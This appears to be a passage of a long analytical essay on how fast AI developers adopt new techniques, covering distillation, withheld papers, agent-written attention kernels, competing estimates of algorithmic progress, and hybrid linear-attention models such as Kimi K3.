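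In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to pretrain its base model contained some AI-generated text.

In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates how much this could have helped. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At about 10,000 tokens each, these would contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. This assumes that the allegation is true and that MiniMax trained on all the text. Researchers have also used a model's characteristic words to try to identify the models whose outputs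 it was trained on. Epoch is unsure how much weight this evidence deserves, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's data.

The results for R1 show how much can be lost in distillation. These are the scores of R1 and of three Qwen models trained on its outputs:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
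| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's mathematical ability, but the smaller ones lost a lot. DeepSeek also released R1's weights and described its training, so other groups could copy the technique as well as the results. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) says this is why advanced reasoning became something developers could download, fine-tune and reuse.

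### What developers with less compute gain

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI considers three ways for such companies to keep up: invent better techniques, copy the leading companies' techniques, or train on the outputs of those companies' models.

Smaller companies probably don't have an advantage in inventing techniques, because the leading companies can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Smaller companies can still produce good ideas, as DeepSeek did with latent attention and GRPO, and having few chips gives them a reason to take risks on efficiency. Copying works in both directions, since the leading companies also read open developers' papers. It also takes time, because a company that learned a rival's whole method on release day might still need three months for a new training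 run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they still have to find out what works even when they can copy.

Unlike the other routes, distillation helps a company that is behind much more than one in front. Epoch guesses that it can reduce the compute needed several-fold, though not tenfold. The evidence is rough. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. A model also usually needs its own reinforcement learning to develop reasoning across many kinds of task. Distillation can therefore shorten the capability lag considerably while doing little to speed up adoption of the underlying technique.

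### Delayed papers and missing details

Leading companies had been delaying papers for years before Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo became public in April 2025. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper for months. OpenAI also didn't release the software it used to train GPT-3, and Nvidia researchers spent time working out comparable methods for Megatron-LM. Meta later used Megatron-LM code for OPT-175B.

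Secrecy seems to work less well once a product has shown what is possible. In 2021, a small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The team knew only the broad design, because DeepMind didn't publish the details until the day the team's own paper came out. The team's program scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced o1's kind of reasoning about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If so, Anthropic spent nearly all of the 165 days between o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on work other than discovering the method.

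A company can probably keep a better optimizer or data recipe secret for longer, because users see only a somewhat better model and can't tell why it improved. An embargo on a paper about such a technique could delay outsiders by the full six months or more. But departing researchers would still remember the technique, and many who left DeepMind went to competitors.

Even open developers omit details that others need. To find out which optimizer trains the router in GLM-5.3, Hernanz had to follow references back through earlier reports to the one on GLM-4.5, which lists the parts that Muon doesn't train. The router isn't on that list, which implies that Muon trains it, but none of the reports states this directly.

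### AI agents that implement techniques

Rivals who have a paper but not its code must write the code themselves, and AI agents can now do some of this work. In *AVO*, from March 2026, Nvidia researchers gave a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 a week to improve an attention kernel for the B200 chip. The agent had the chip's manuals, FlashAttention-4's source code and a program that tested each new version's correctness and speed. It tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions.

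FlashAttention rescales its running output when a larger score turns up. The agent's kernel had been checking whether rescaling was necessary, which made groups of threads wait for each other. In one change, the agent removed this check and had the kernel always multiply by a factor, using 1 when no rescaling was needed. This made attention 8.1% faster when every token can attend to every other, and causal attention 1.6% faster.

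On causal attention, the final kernel was 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4% to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's cuDNN. The main tests covered only the forward pass, so they don't show that the agent could have produced a complete kernel for training. They also don't show that the agent could have replaced the months of human work behind FlashAttention-4, because it was able to study that kernel.

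Later tasks were closer to what a developer does when adopting a technique. The agent adapted its kernel to grouped-query attention in about 30 minutes, without human guidance. In separate 24-hour runs, it wrote a mixture-of-experts kernel 1.60 times as fast as the expert-written reference and a sparse-attention kernel 1.49 times as fast as MiniMax's own. If agents can do this reliably, fast software for a new chip or a new kind of layer could be ready in days instead of months.

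Agents are unusually well suited to writing kernels, because a program can quickly check whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs. A new optimizer or architecture takes much longer to judge. To learn that HybridNorm fails at 3 billion parameters, an agent would have had to do the larger training runs, just as people did. Agents may still help with the reading and coding that come before such runs. Hugging Face now offers a command that opens papers in a terminal, which it describes as "particularly handy for coding agents". In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the research speedup companies were getting from their own models was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Companies with the most chips could then run the most agents, which might help them adopt techniques faster than their rivals.

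## Whether the adopted techniques were increments or new ideas

Frontier systems have adopted both the transformer and a faster attention kernel, but few people would call them the same kind of advance. One way to separate small improvements from large ones is to measure how much training compute they save. For language models, published estimates of these savings range from under 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year. The range is wide mostly because the estimates include different things.

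### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the prediction errors of 231 models on Wikipedia articles and an older set of texts, the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law in which every parameter and training token counts for more in later years. In place of the parameter count N and token count D, the law uses

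N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates of improvement. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given error had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, by their extrapolation, better techniques did as much as 22,000 times more compute would have done. (Later papers usually date this gain to 2012–2023.) Actual compute grew about a million-fold, so even on this estimate developers gained more from spending than from techniques.

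Because a and b don't depend on N or D, the formula assumes that techniques improve efficiency by the same factor in small models as in large ones. Ho and colleagues warned that this might be wrong, and said they had not directly observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

### Testing the techniques one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how many times as much compute the model needed to reach the same error. This factor is the component's compute-equivalent gain.

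| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Pre-norm instead of post-norm | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of the original position vectors | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of an older activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Multiplying such figures exaggerates the total, because the components work best together. The separate gains from the changes between an early transformer and a modern one multiply to 3.55x, but making all the changes at once gave only 1.33x. Going from an LSTM, the usual recurrent network before the transformer, to a modern transformer gave 7.9x. Multiplying that by published estimates for mixture-of-experts (2x), better data (3x) and better tokenizers (1.6x) gives a total of about 76x, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

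Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They fitted the results to

L − 1.9 = A / C^s

where L is the prediction error, C is the training compute in arithmetic operations, and 1.9 is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The transformer had A = 86.2 and s = 0.093, and the LSTM had A = 39.7 and s = 0.067. Since the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows, its advantage keeps widening. Setting the two curves equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer:

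| Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute for the same error | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 5.4 × 10²² | 540 |
| 10²² | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

Suppose a developer adopts this transformer, never improves it, and raises compute tenfold every two years. Over four years, its compute rises from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and its gain over the LSTM rises from 91-fold to 540-fold. The developer's techniques would appear to improve by 56% a year if measured against the LSTM, but not at all if measured against its first transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem with a realistic series of models, where progress was 63% a year against LSTMs and zero against ordinary dense transformers.

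The second large scale-dependent improvement was the Chinchilla rule, Google DeepMind's 2022 scaling law for balancing model size and data. For a developer with ten times as much compute, it recommends making the model 2.8 times as large and training it on 3.5 times as much text. OpenAI's 2020 advice was to make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. The mistake in that advice mattered little in small runs but wasted a lot of compute in large ones.

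At the compute used for large models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer, a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla rule and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they could account for. These multiply to about 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, because the factors multiply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the remaining 2.6-fold gain into a rate of about 9% a year.

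The total is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930 when they presented the work at the ICML conference in 2026, then lowered it that November. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The finding that two changes outweigh all the others is more reliable, since it held in all of these checks.

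Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, largely accepts the criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading, because the gains they attributed to a stream of new algorithms may have come from better data and scaling up a few old ideas.

### Byrnes's five categories

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes drew a stronger conclusion in February 2026. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that once developers had the transformer and the right settings for it, changes to the learning algorithm added probably less than 10-fold between 2018 and 2026, or about 30% a year. He sorts progress into five categories:

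| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Mixture-of-experts, optimizers, SwiGLU | Under 10-fold since 2018 |
| Longer texts | Multi-query and latent attention | Important, but no figure |
| Optimization for particular hardware | FlashAttention, parallel training, speculative decoding | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, then a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | Important, but no overall figure |
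| Changes that efficiency doesn't measure | RLHF, reasoning training, image input | None |

Hardware optimization has a ceiling because a chip can't run faster than its peak speed. According to a commenter on the essay, large training runs reached 30% of peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 (PaLM) and about 40% in 2024 (Llama 3.1). Engineers did a great deal of work in those years, but much of it went into keeping efficiency from falling as clusters grew.

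Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's performance for $73 of computing, compared with the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. He divided the 600-fold saving into guessed factors, which he chose so that they would multiply to the total: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimization and 8 from data.

An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) provides better support. Patel and Han retrained published recipes from 2019 to 2025 on the public datasets of those years. Newer model designs made training 3.7 times as compute-efficient (24% a year), and newer data made it 12 times as efficient (51% a year). The models were small and the tests easy, and careful data filtering may help small models more than large ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model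 Development?* (2026) statistically compared non-reasoning models and found a similar 7.5-fold gain from techniques that all developers shared. Compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold in the same period.

The main objection to Byrnes is that nobody has tested most of the newer techniques in this way. The same commenter listed more than a dozen from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's reports, and estimated that Muon alone gives about a 2-fold gain. Byrnes allowed another factor of two for techniques he had left out, which may be too little. But gains overlapped in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason not to multiply together the gains from a long list of techniques.

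### The higher estimates

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed at a much higher figure, with techniques cutting the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. He wrote that frontier companies regularly found small savings of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold ones, and occasionally 10-fold ones.

A fourfold gain each year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible for models that still resemble GPT-2. But Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, and he cited a rate of only 1.68-fold a year from his team's 2020 paper. He also knows about techniques that outsiders don't.

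Byrnes suspects that some of the fourfold rate is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication slows each chip from 60% of its peak speed to 40%. If the company's engineers then restore the 60%, the cluster becomes 1.5 times as fast, but each chip does no more than it did before the expansion. A forecaster who multiplies this gain by the growth in chips counts it twice.

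The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each score on a benchmark index, it finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. According to the full version, the results for single score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 57-fold.

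The results vary so widely that the average is not very informative. The author's own estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and it also includes distillation, better data and reasoning training. A small model that learns from a large one's outputs is cheap to train only because somebody already paid to train the large one, so fast catch-up doesn't imply equally fast progress at the frontier.

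| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.24 | Model design, 2019–2025, small models |
| Byrnes | about 1.3 | Learning algorithms since 2018 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Pretraining, 2012–2023, including gains that grew with scale |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Amodei | about 4 | Techniques in use in early 2025 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | 10 | All training, including data and post-training |
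| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 |

Most of these figures can be true together. Learning algorithms may have improved by 30% a year while data, post-training and distillation made a given score several times cheaper to achieve. Amodei's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others because he didn't specify what it covered.

### Three tests for each technique

Judging whether a technique was an increment takes more than measuring its savings. It also helps to ask whether the technique computes the same result with fewer resources, whether its gain grows as developers train with more compute, and whether it produces behaviour that more compute on the old method would not have produced.

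| Technique | First-use lag (months) | Same result, cheaper? | Gain grows with compute? | New behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | at most 9 | Yes | No, but it grows with text length | No |
| PagedAttention | at most 23 | Yes | No | No |
| Speculative decoding | at most 25 | Yes | No | No |
| Pre-norm | 5 | No | Little sign | No |
| Rotary position embedding | 14 | No | Little sign | No |
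| RMSNorm | 26 | No | Little sign | No |
| SwiGLU | 26 | No | Little sign | No |
| LoRA | unknown | No | Unknown | No |
| Muon | at most 9 | No | Unknown | No |
| Direct preference optimization | 14 | No | Unknown | No |
| Grouped-query attention | 2 | No | Yes, in memory saved | No |
| Latent attention | 0 (in-house) | No | Yes, in memory saved | No |
| Mixture-of-experts | 59 | No | Probably | No |
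| Chinchilla rule | 0 (in-house) | No | Yes | No |
| Transformer | at most 16 (BERT) | No | Yes | In practice, yes |
| RLHF | 65 (ChatGPT) | No | Probably | Yes, though imitation gives some of it |
| Reasoning training | 11 (GRPO to R1) | No | Probably | Probably |

The "little sign" entries are based on Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of an early transformer with a modern one. The early transformer's error fell almost as fast with compute as the modern one's (s was 0.089, compared with 0.093). The entries on memory follow Josephson (2025), who points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that multi-query attention seemed to offer little in 2019 because small models had memory to spare.

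The gain from mixture-of-experts is the most doubtful estimate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain based on the literature, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted scaling laws to mixture-of-experts models and predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10²² operations, rising with compute. If that is right, frontier models' advantage over dense transformers has also grown with compute, again partly without any new invention.

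The table shows no simple link between how new an idea was and how long it took to reach a frontier system. The transformer took at most 16 months, while RMSNorm, which saves about 9%, took 26. Two of the three techniques that give the same result with fewer resources look slow, but their lags are upper bounds because their use was disclosed late. A technique's prerequisites, such as good base models for RLHF, seem to explain the long lags better than its novelty does.

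Measured efficiency gains can also understate an increment's value. Patel and Han argue that pre-norm, FlashAttention and mixture-of-experts contributed mainly by making more compute usable. A developer can't improve a model by buying more compute if training breaks down or the chips run out of memory. Such techniques look nearly worthless in small-scale tests because neither problem occurs there.

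### RLHF and reasoning training

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text and left out post-training, so RLHF hardly shows up in their figures.

One reader of Byrnes's essay replied that RLHF and reasoning training can count as efficiency gains after all, since a small model trained with them can match a larger one trained without them. For example, raters preferred even a small version of InstructGPT to GPT-3. But they preferred it for following instructions, which doesn't mean it knew as much as GPT-3. Their preference suggests that making GPT-3 somewhat larger would not have given users what they wanted, though training it to imitate good answers would have achieved part of the improvement.

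Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning training improved the first reasoning models' results on mathematics and science tests as much as 10 times more pretraining compute would have. Taken literally, this means reasoning training was an efficiency gain like any other, and a developer could eventually have matched it by scaling up.

Events at OpenAI suggest otherwise. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger pretrained model, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The comparison is imperfect because SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI had pretraining problems at the time, which it later fixed. Reasoning models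 also use far more compute on each answer, which training compute figures don't include.

A broader study suggests the same. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best benchmark scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits estimated from older models still described newer ones well. The limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising, probably because post-training improved, although better mathematical data could have contributed.

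Reasoning training probably also depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. With GRPO and 16 attempts per question, a model that solves a problem 20% of the time produces at least one correct answer in 97% of groups. That falls to 15% of groups at a success rate of 1%, and to 0.16% at a success rate of 0.01%, so a weak model would learn almost nothing from the same training. But nobody has measured how the gain grows with compute, and Forethought doubts that a clean experiment is possible, because the result depends on all the earlier stages of training.

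### Judging a technique before its results are in

The third test is hard to apply even to the transformer, because whether it merely saved compute or made new behaviour possible depends on how much compute one assumes is available. By the fitted curves, an LSTM would need 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations to match a transformer trained with 10²². That is about half of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, so a rich company could now pay for the operations. It still couldn't use them well, because a recurrent network has to process each text one position at a time. To match a transformer trained with 10²⁵ operations, the LSTM would need about 5 × 10²⁹, thousands of times the GPT-5 estimate.

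The question would have been even harder to answer in 2017. In very small training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer's gain over an LSTM is only about 6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important technique whose benefit depends on scale can look modest, or even harmful, until someone tests it in a large run.

Opinions still differ on whether reasoning training was a new idea or an increment. Amodei calls it a paradigm shift because it gave developers a new kind of training to scale up. But he considers DeepSeek-V3, with its many engineering improvements, a greater innovation than R1, which applied the new paradigm but mostly repeated what OpenAI had done. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) treats few-shot prompting, human feedback and reasoning as successive paradigms, although a historian of model architecture could group all three under the transformer.

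Only the first test can be settled when a paper is published, since anyone can check the mathematics. The second requires training runs at several sizes, and for mixture-of-experts, researchers reached opposite conclusions two years apart. The third may take years of use to settle, so the last column of the table is a judgement made in hindsight. Developers deciding whether to adopt RLHF in 2017 or mixture-of-experts in 2020 could not have relied on that judgement.

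## Whether fast adoption would extend to a new kind of AI

Most of the techniques that frontier systems have adopted since 2017 changed one part of a transformer or one stage of its training. Some of them spread quickly, which could mean that developers with so much money and so many chips adopt any useful idea quickly, and would do the same with a replacement for the language model. These techniques may instead have spread quickly because they worked with the chips, data and training methods that developers already had. In that case, an idea that needed new ones could take far longer.

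### Why a new paradigm might spread quickly

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that companies could adopt a new AI paradigm without repeating the scaling up that took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. If someone invented such a paradigm in 2030, he argues, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of the human brain. He is replying to people who think that human-level AI must be far away because language models can't lead to it.

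Alexander also expects that candidates for a new kind of AI already exist. Companies have little reason to risk an unproven approach while language models keep improving as they get larger. If that improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the existing proposals, before progress resumed where it left off.

Alexander estimates how soon someone will find the new paradigm using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In a common version, something that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years. There is a 25% chance of one within three years, because the chance of none is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates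 to 2010, the 25% mark comes after about five years. An estimate based on a single waiting time is very rough. The adoption lag still matters, because if companies needed another five years to develop the idea, three years would become eight.

The dates only partly support Alexander's account of the years before ChatGPT. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper 35 months after the transformer paper and released ChatGPT 30 months later. It spent much of those 30 months collecting customers' requests, training labellers and learning to use human feedback. A new paradigm might need similar work, which more chips would not necessarily speed up.

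Companies might also have to repeat some of the scaling work. They would keep their buildings, power supplies and chips, but much of their software is for dividing transformers among those chips, and they might have to rewrite it. The chips are also best at multiplying large matrices. Recurrent networks used them inefficiently during training, and a new kind of AI could have a similar problem.

### Why it might take much longer

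The best published basis for expecting slower adoption is Rodney Brooks's account, in which an idea goes through a long incubation before a gold rush of frequent tweaks. If that is right, the short lags since 2017 show how quickly companies improve an idea that already works, and the next breakthrough would first need a long incubation of its own.

The transformer's design makes such tweaks easy. Engineers can replace one kind of layer, then train the new model on the same text and judge it with the same tests. A more radical idea would lose some of the transformer's advantages. For example, companies serve chatbots cheaply because a chip can read one set of weights for many users at once. If a system changed all its weights as it learned from each user, each would need a separate copy, and most of that saving would disappear.

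This argument also has a weakness, because reasoning training required a new training method and new kinds of problems, yet rivals released comparable models within months. They could start from language models that were already trained, though, and someone who expects slower adoption would count that as another advantage of building on the transformer.

### Byrnes's case for sudden maturity

Steven Byrnes expects a new AI paradigm to take a lot of work before it looks useful, and very little afterwards. He guesses that researchers would need at most about 30 person-years to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. He estimates that the paradigm would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years or less.

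He bases part of his case on the history of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* contrasts two views of machine learning. In one, researchers who find a working approach soon get close to the best efficiency it allows. In the other, they need thousands of person-years to discover a long series of improvements. His low estimate of the efficiency gains since the transformer supports the first view.

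Byrnes gives two reasons why the next paradigm might mature even faster than language models did. He expects it to resemble the learning algorithm of the human brain, so it would not require collecting huge amounts of training data. He also expects it to need very little computing power, which would let researchers run many experiments in the time it takes to train one large language model.

Both reasons depend on Byrnes's guess about what the paradigm will be. A common objection is that a powerful new approach would first appear in useful but weaker versions, which would attract money and give everyone some warning. Byrnes replies that a new approach would struggle to get attention until it did something that language models couldn't. His forecast is therefore compatible with Brooks's long incubation. He disagrees with the slower view mainly about what happens once the idea works.

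### Techniques that failed or are still waiting

Nearly all the techniques that people cite as examples of fast adoption succeeded. In the 2021 paper *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Sharan Narang and colleagues investigated why so few changes to the transformer had caught on. They compared more than 40 changes with the standard design on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation, keeping the training settings fixed. SwiGLU did well in these tests.

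Most of the changes did not help. Those that did were mainly of three kinds:

- small changes, such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm;
- changes that added parameters or made the model slower;
- changes that researchers had originally developed in the same code, such as mixture-of-experts.

Larger departures from the standard design tended to do badly. Replacing attention with dynamic convolution, for example, lowered the translation score from 26.6 to 17.0 BLEU.

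Narang and colleagues checked whether their own code or settings explained the poor results. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had performed disappointingly. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best reached an error of 2.265, worse than the standard transformer's 2.182. They concluded that improvements often don't carry over to other code and tasks.

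Software affected the results in at least one case. A technique called product key memory lowered the prediction error but trained at 0.25 steps per second, compared with 3.5 for the standard transformer. The team attributed part of the slowdown to an inefficient implementation. A developer looking only at speed would have rejected a technique that might have been worth using with better code.

Attention residuals give another reason to be careful about calling a technique a failure. They let each layer of a model draw more on some earlier layers than others, instead of adding them all equally. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested them in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and its average benchmark score fell from 48.3% to 42.2%. Two months later, Moonshot announced the far larger Kimi K3, which uses attention residuals. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot found that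 they improved results slightly but consistently, for about 4% more training cost.

Hyper-connections, which widen the residual stream into several channels, had a similar history. They lowered the score in Zhao and colleagues' test and made training break down at 3 billion parameters, but DeepSeek used a more constrained version in DeepSeek-V4. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method and tested only one variant of attention residuals. Some techniques that fail a controlled test may just need a better version or different settings.

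Leaving out techniques that would work but haven't been adopted yet makes the average lag too short. Suppose researchers publish ten techniques in January 2020. Developers adopt two after 6 months, two after 24 months and one after 60 months. Three others don't work. The last two would work, but by January 2025 nobody has tried them in a large model.

| Calculation | Techniques counted | Average lag |
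|---|---|---|
| Adopted by January 2023 | 4 | 15 months |
| Adopted by January 2025 | 5 | 24 months |
| All that work, including the two still waiting | 7 | at least 34 months |

In the last row, each technique not yet adopted counts as a lag of 60 months, the shortest it could still have, so the true average could be much longer.

The three techniques that don't work should not count against the claim that companies absorb useful ideas quickly. But nobody has a complete list of useful ideas, and adoption is one of the main signs that an idea is useful. If only adopted techniques count as useful, the field adopts every useful technique by definition. Failures also slow the adoption of good ideas, because developers have to spend time and chips finding out which ideas work.

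### Replacing most of the attention layers

Neither of these studies tested designs that replace attention with a running memory, the largest departure from the transformer that has reached leading open-weight models. An ordinary attention layer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token. A state-space layer compresses everything it has processed into a memory of fixed size. With a memory of just one number, h, it would compute

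hₜ = a hₜ₋₁ + b xₜ, yₜ = c hₜ

where xₜ is the input for token t and yₜ is the output. The number a sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, b sets how much of the new token it adds, and c sets how it reads the result.

Earlier state-space models used the same a, b and c for every token, so they couldn't keep important words in memory for longer than unimportant ones. If a is 0.9, only 0.5% of any stored value remains after 50 more tokens. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, December 2023) made these numbers depend on the token. The model computes a step size Δ for each token, and in a simple case a is e^(−Δ) and b is 1 − e^(−Δ). With a Δ of 0.01, the layer keeps 99% of its memory and stores almost nothing from the new token, while with a Δ of 3 it keeps 5% and mostly stores the new token.

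The change made training harder. When the numbers were constant, software could process all positions of a text in parallel as a convolution, which applies the same pattern of weights at each position. Mamba couldn't use this method, so it needed a new algorithm that computed the recurrence efficiently and kept the enlarged memory on the chip, much as FlashAttention does with attention scores. Tri Dao worked on both. Gu and Dao reported that the largest Mamba language model, with about 3 billion parameters, matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

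Linear attention, which dates from 2020, also uses a memory of fixed size. The version in Kimi K3, called Kimi Delta Attention, stores a matrix S for each head. According to *Stuck on "A"* (2026), it updates the matrix for each token like this:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix. The numbers in α make old information fade, and β sets how strongly the new value replaces whatever S holds under the same key. The layer reads the memory by multiplying S by a query.

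Suppose the memory holds the value 10 under a key of length 1, stored values don't decay, and a token arrives with the same key and the value 20. If β is 0.75, the memory then holds 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 20, or 17.5. The simplest form of linear attention would add 20 without removing any of the old value, so the memory would hold 30.

Each of these matrices in K3 has 128 rows and 128 columns, so it holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is. An ordinary attention head of the same size stores 256 numbers per token, so after a million tokens it would hold 256 million, more than 15,000 times as many.

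But a memory of fixed size can't keep every detail. Raschka explains that such layers are less precise than full attention at retrieving specific parts of earlier text. Developers have therefore built hybrids that keep some attention layers.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Layers with a fixed-size memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | December 2023 | 3 billion | all |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion | 20 of 27 |
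| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion | 3 of every 4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 69 of 93 |

The layer counts for Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Nvidia used Mamba itself in a hybrid with 120 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens and described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). A version with 550 billion parameters followed in June 2026, 30 months after the Mamba paper.

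The main benefit of a hybrid design is speed on long texts. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the largest version produced 4.8 times as much text per second as Kimi K2.6, with similar accuracy, when reading 8,000 tokens and writing 64,000. It was only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid. NVIDIA ran its own model on different serving software from the others, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

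Lower quality seems to have held these designs back for years. Gu and Dao wrote in 2023 that no efficient alternative to attention had yet been shown to work well at scale across different kinds of data. Almost two years later, *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) reported the first such hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Moonshot announced K3 nine months later.

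Moonshot also had to write new software to train and serve K3. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, describes the special kernels and methods of dividing the work that made the new layers fast enough to train. When many requests begin with the same text, a server can normally reuse the stored keys and values up to any token. A linear-attention layer overwrites its memory, so the server has to save copies of that memory along the way. Moonshot says in its launch post for Kimi K3 that it wrote code for this and contributed it to vLLM.

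Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimization. If models keep getting better at this work, a lack of software may delay the next unusual design less.

Moonshot kept all 69 linear-attention layers in K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so it evidently still considered them worthwhile. Not all other developers had followed. In February, for example, Z.ai reduced the computation GLM-5 needs for long texts by using sparse attention, which keeps information about every token but computes attention over only some of them. Closed developers rarely describe their layers, so they may have adopted linear attention earlier or not at all.

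### Muon as a comparison

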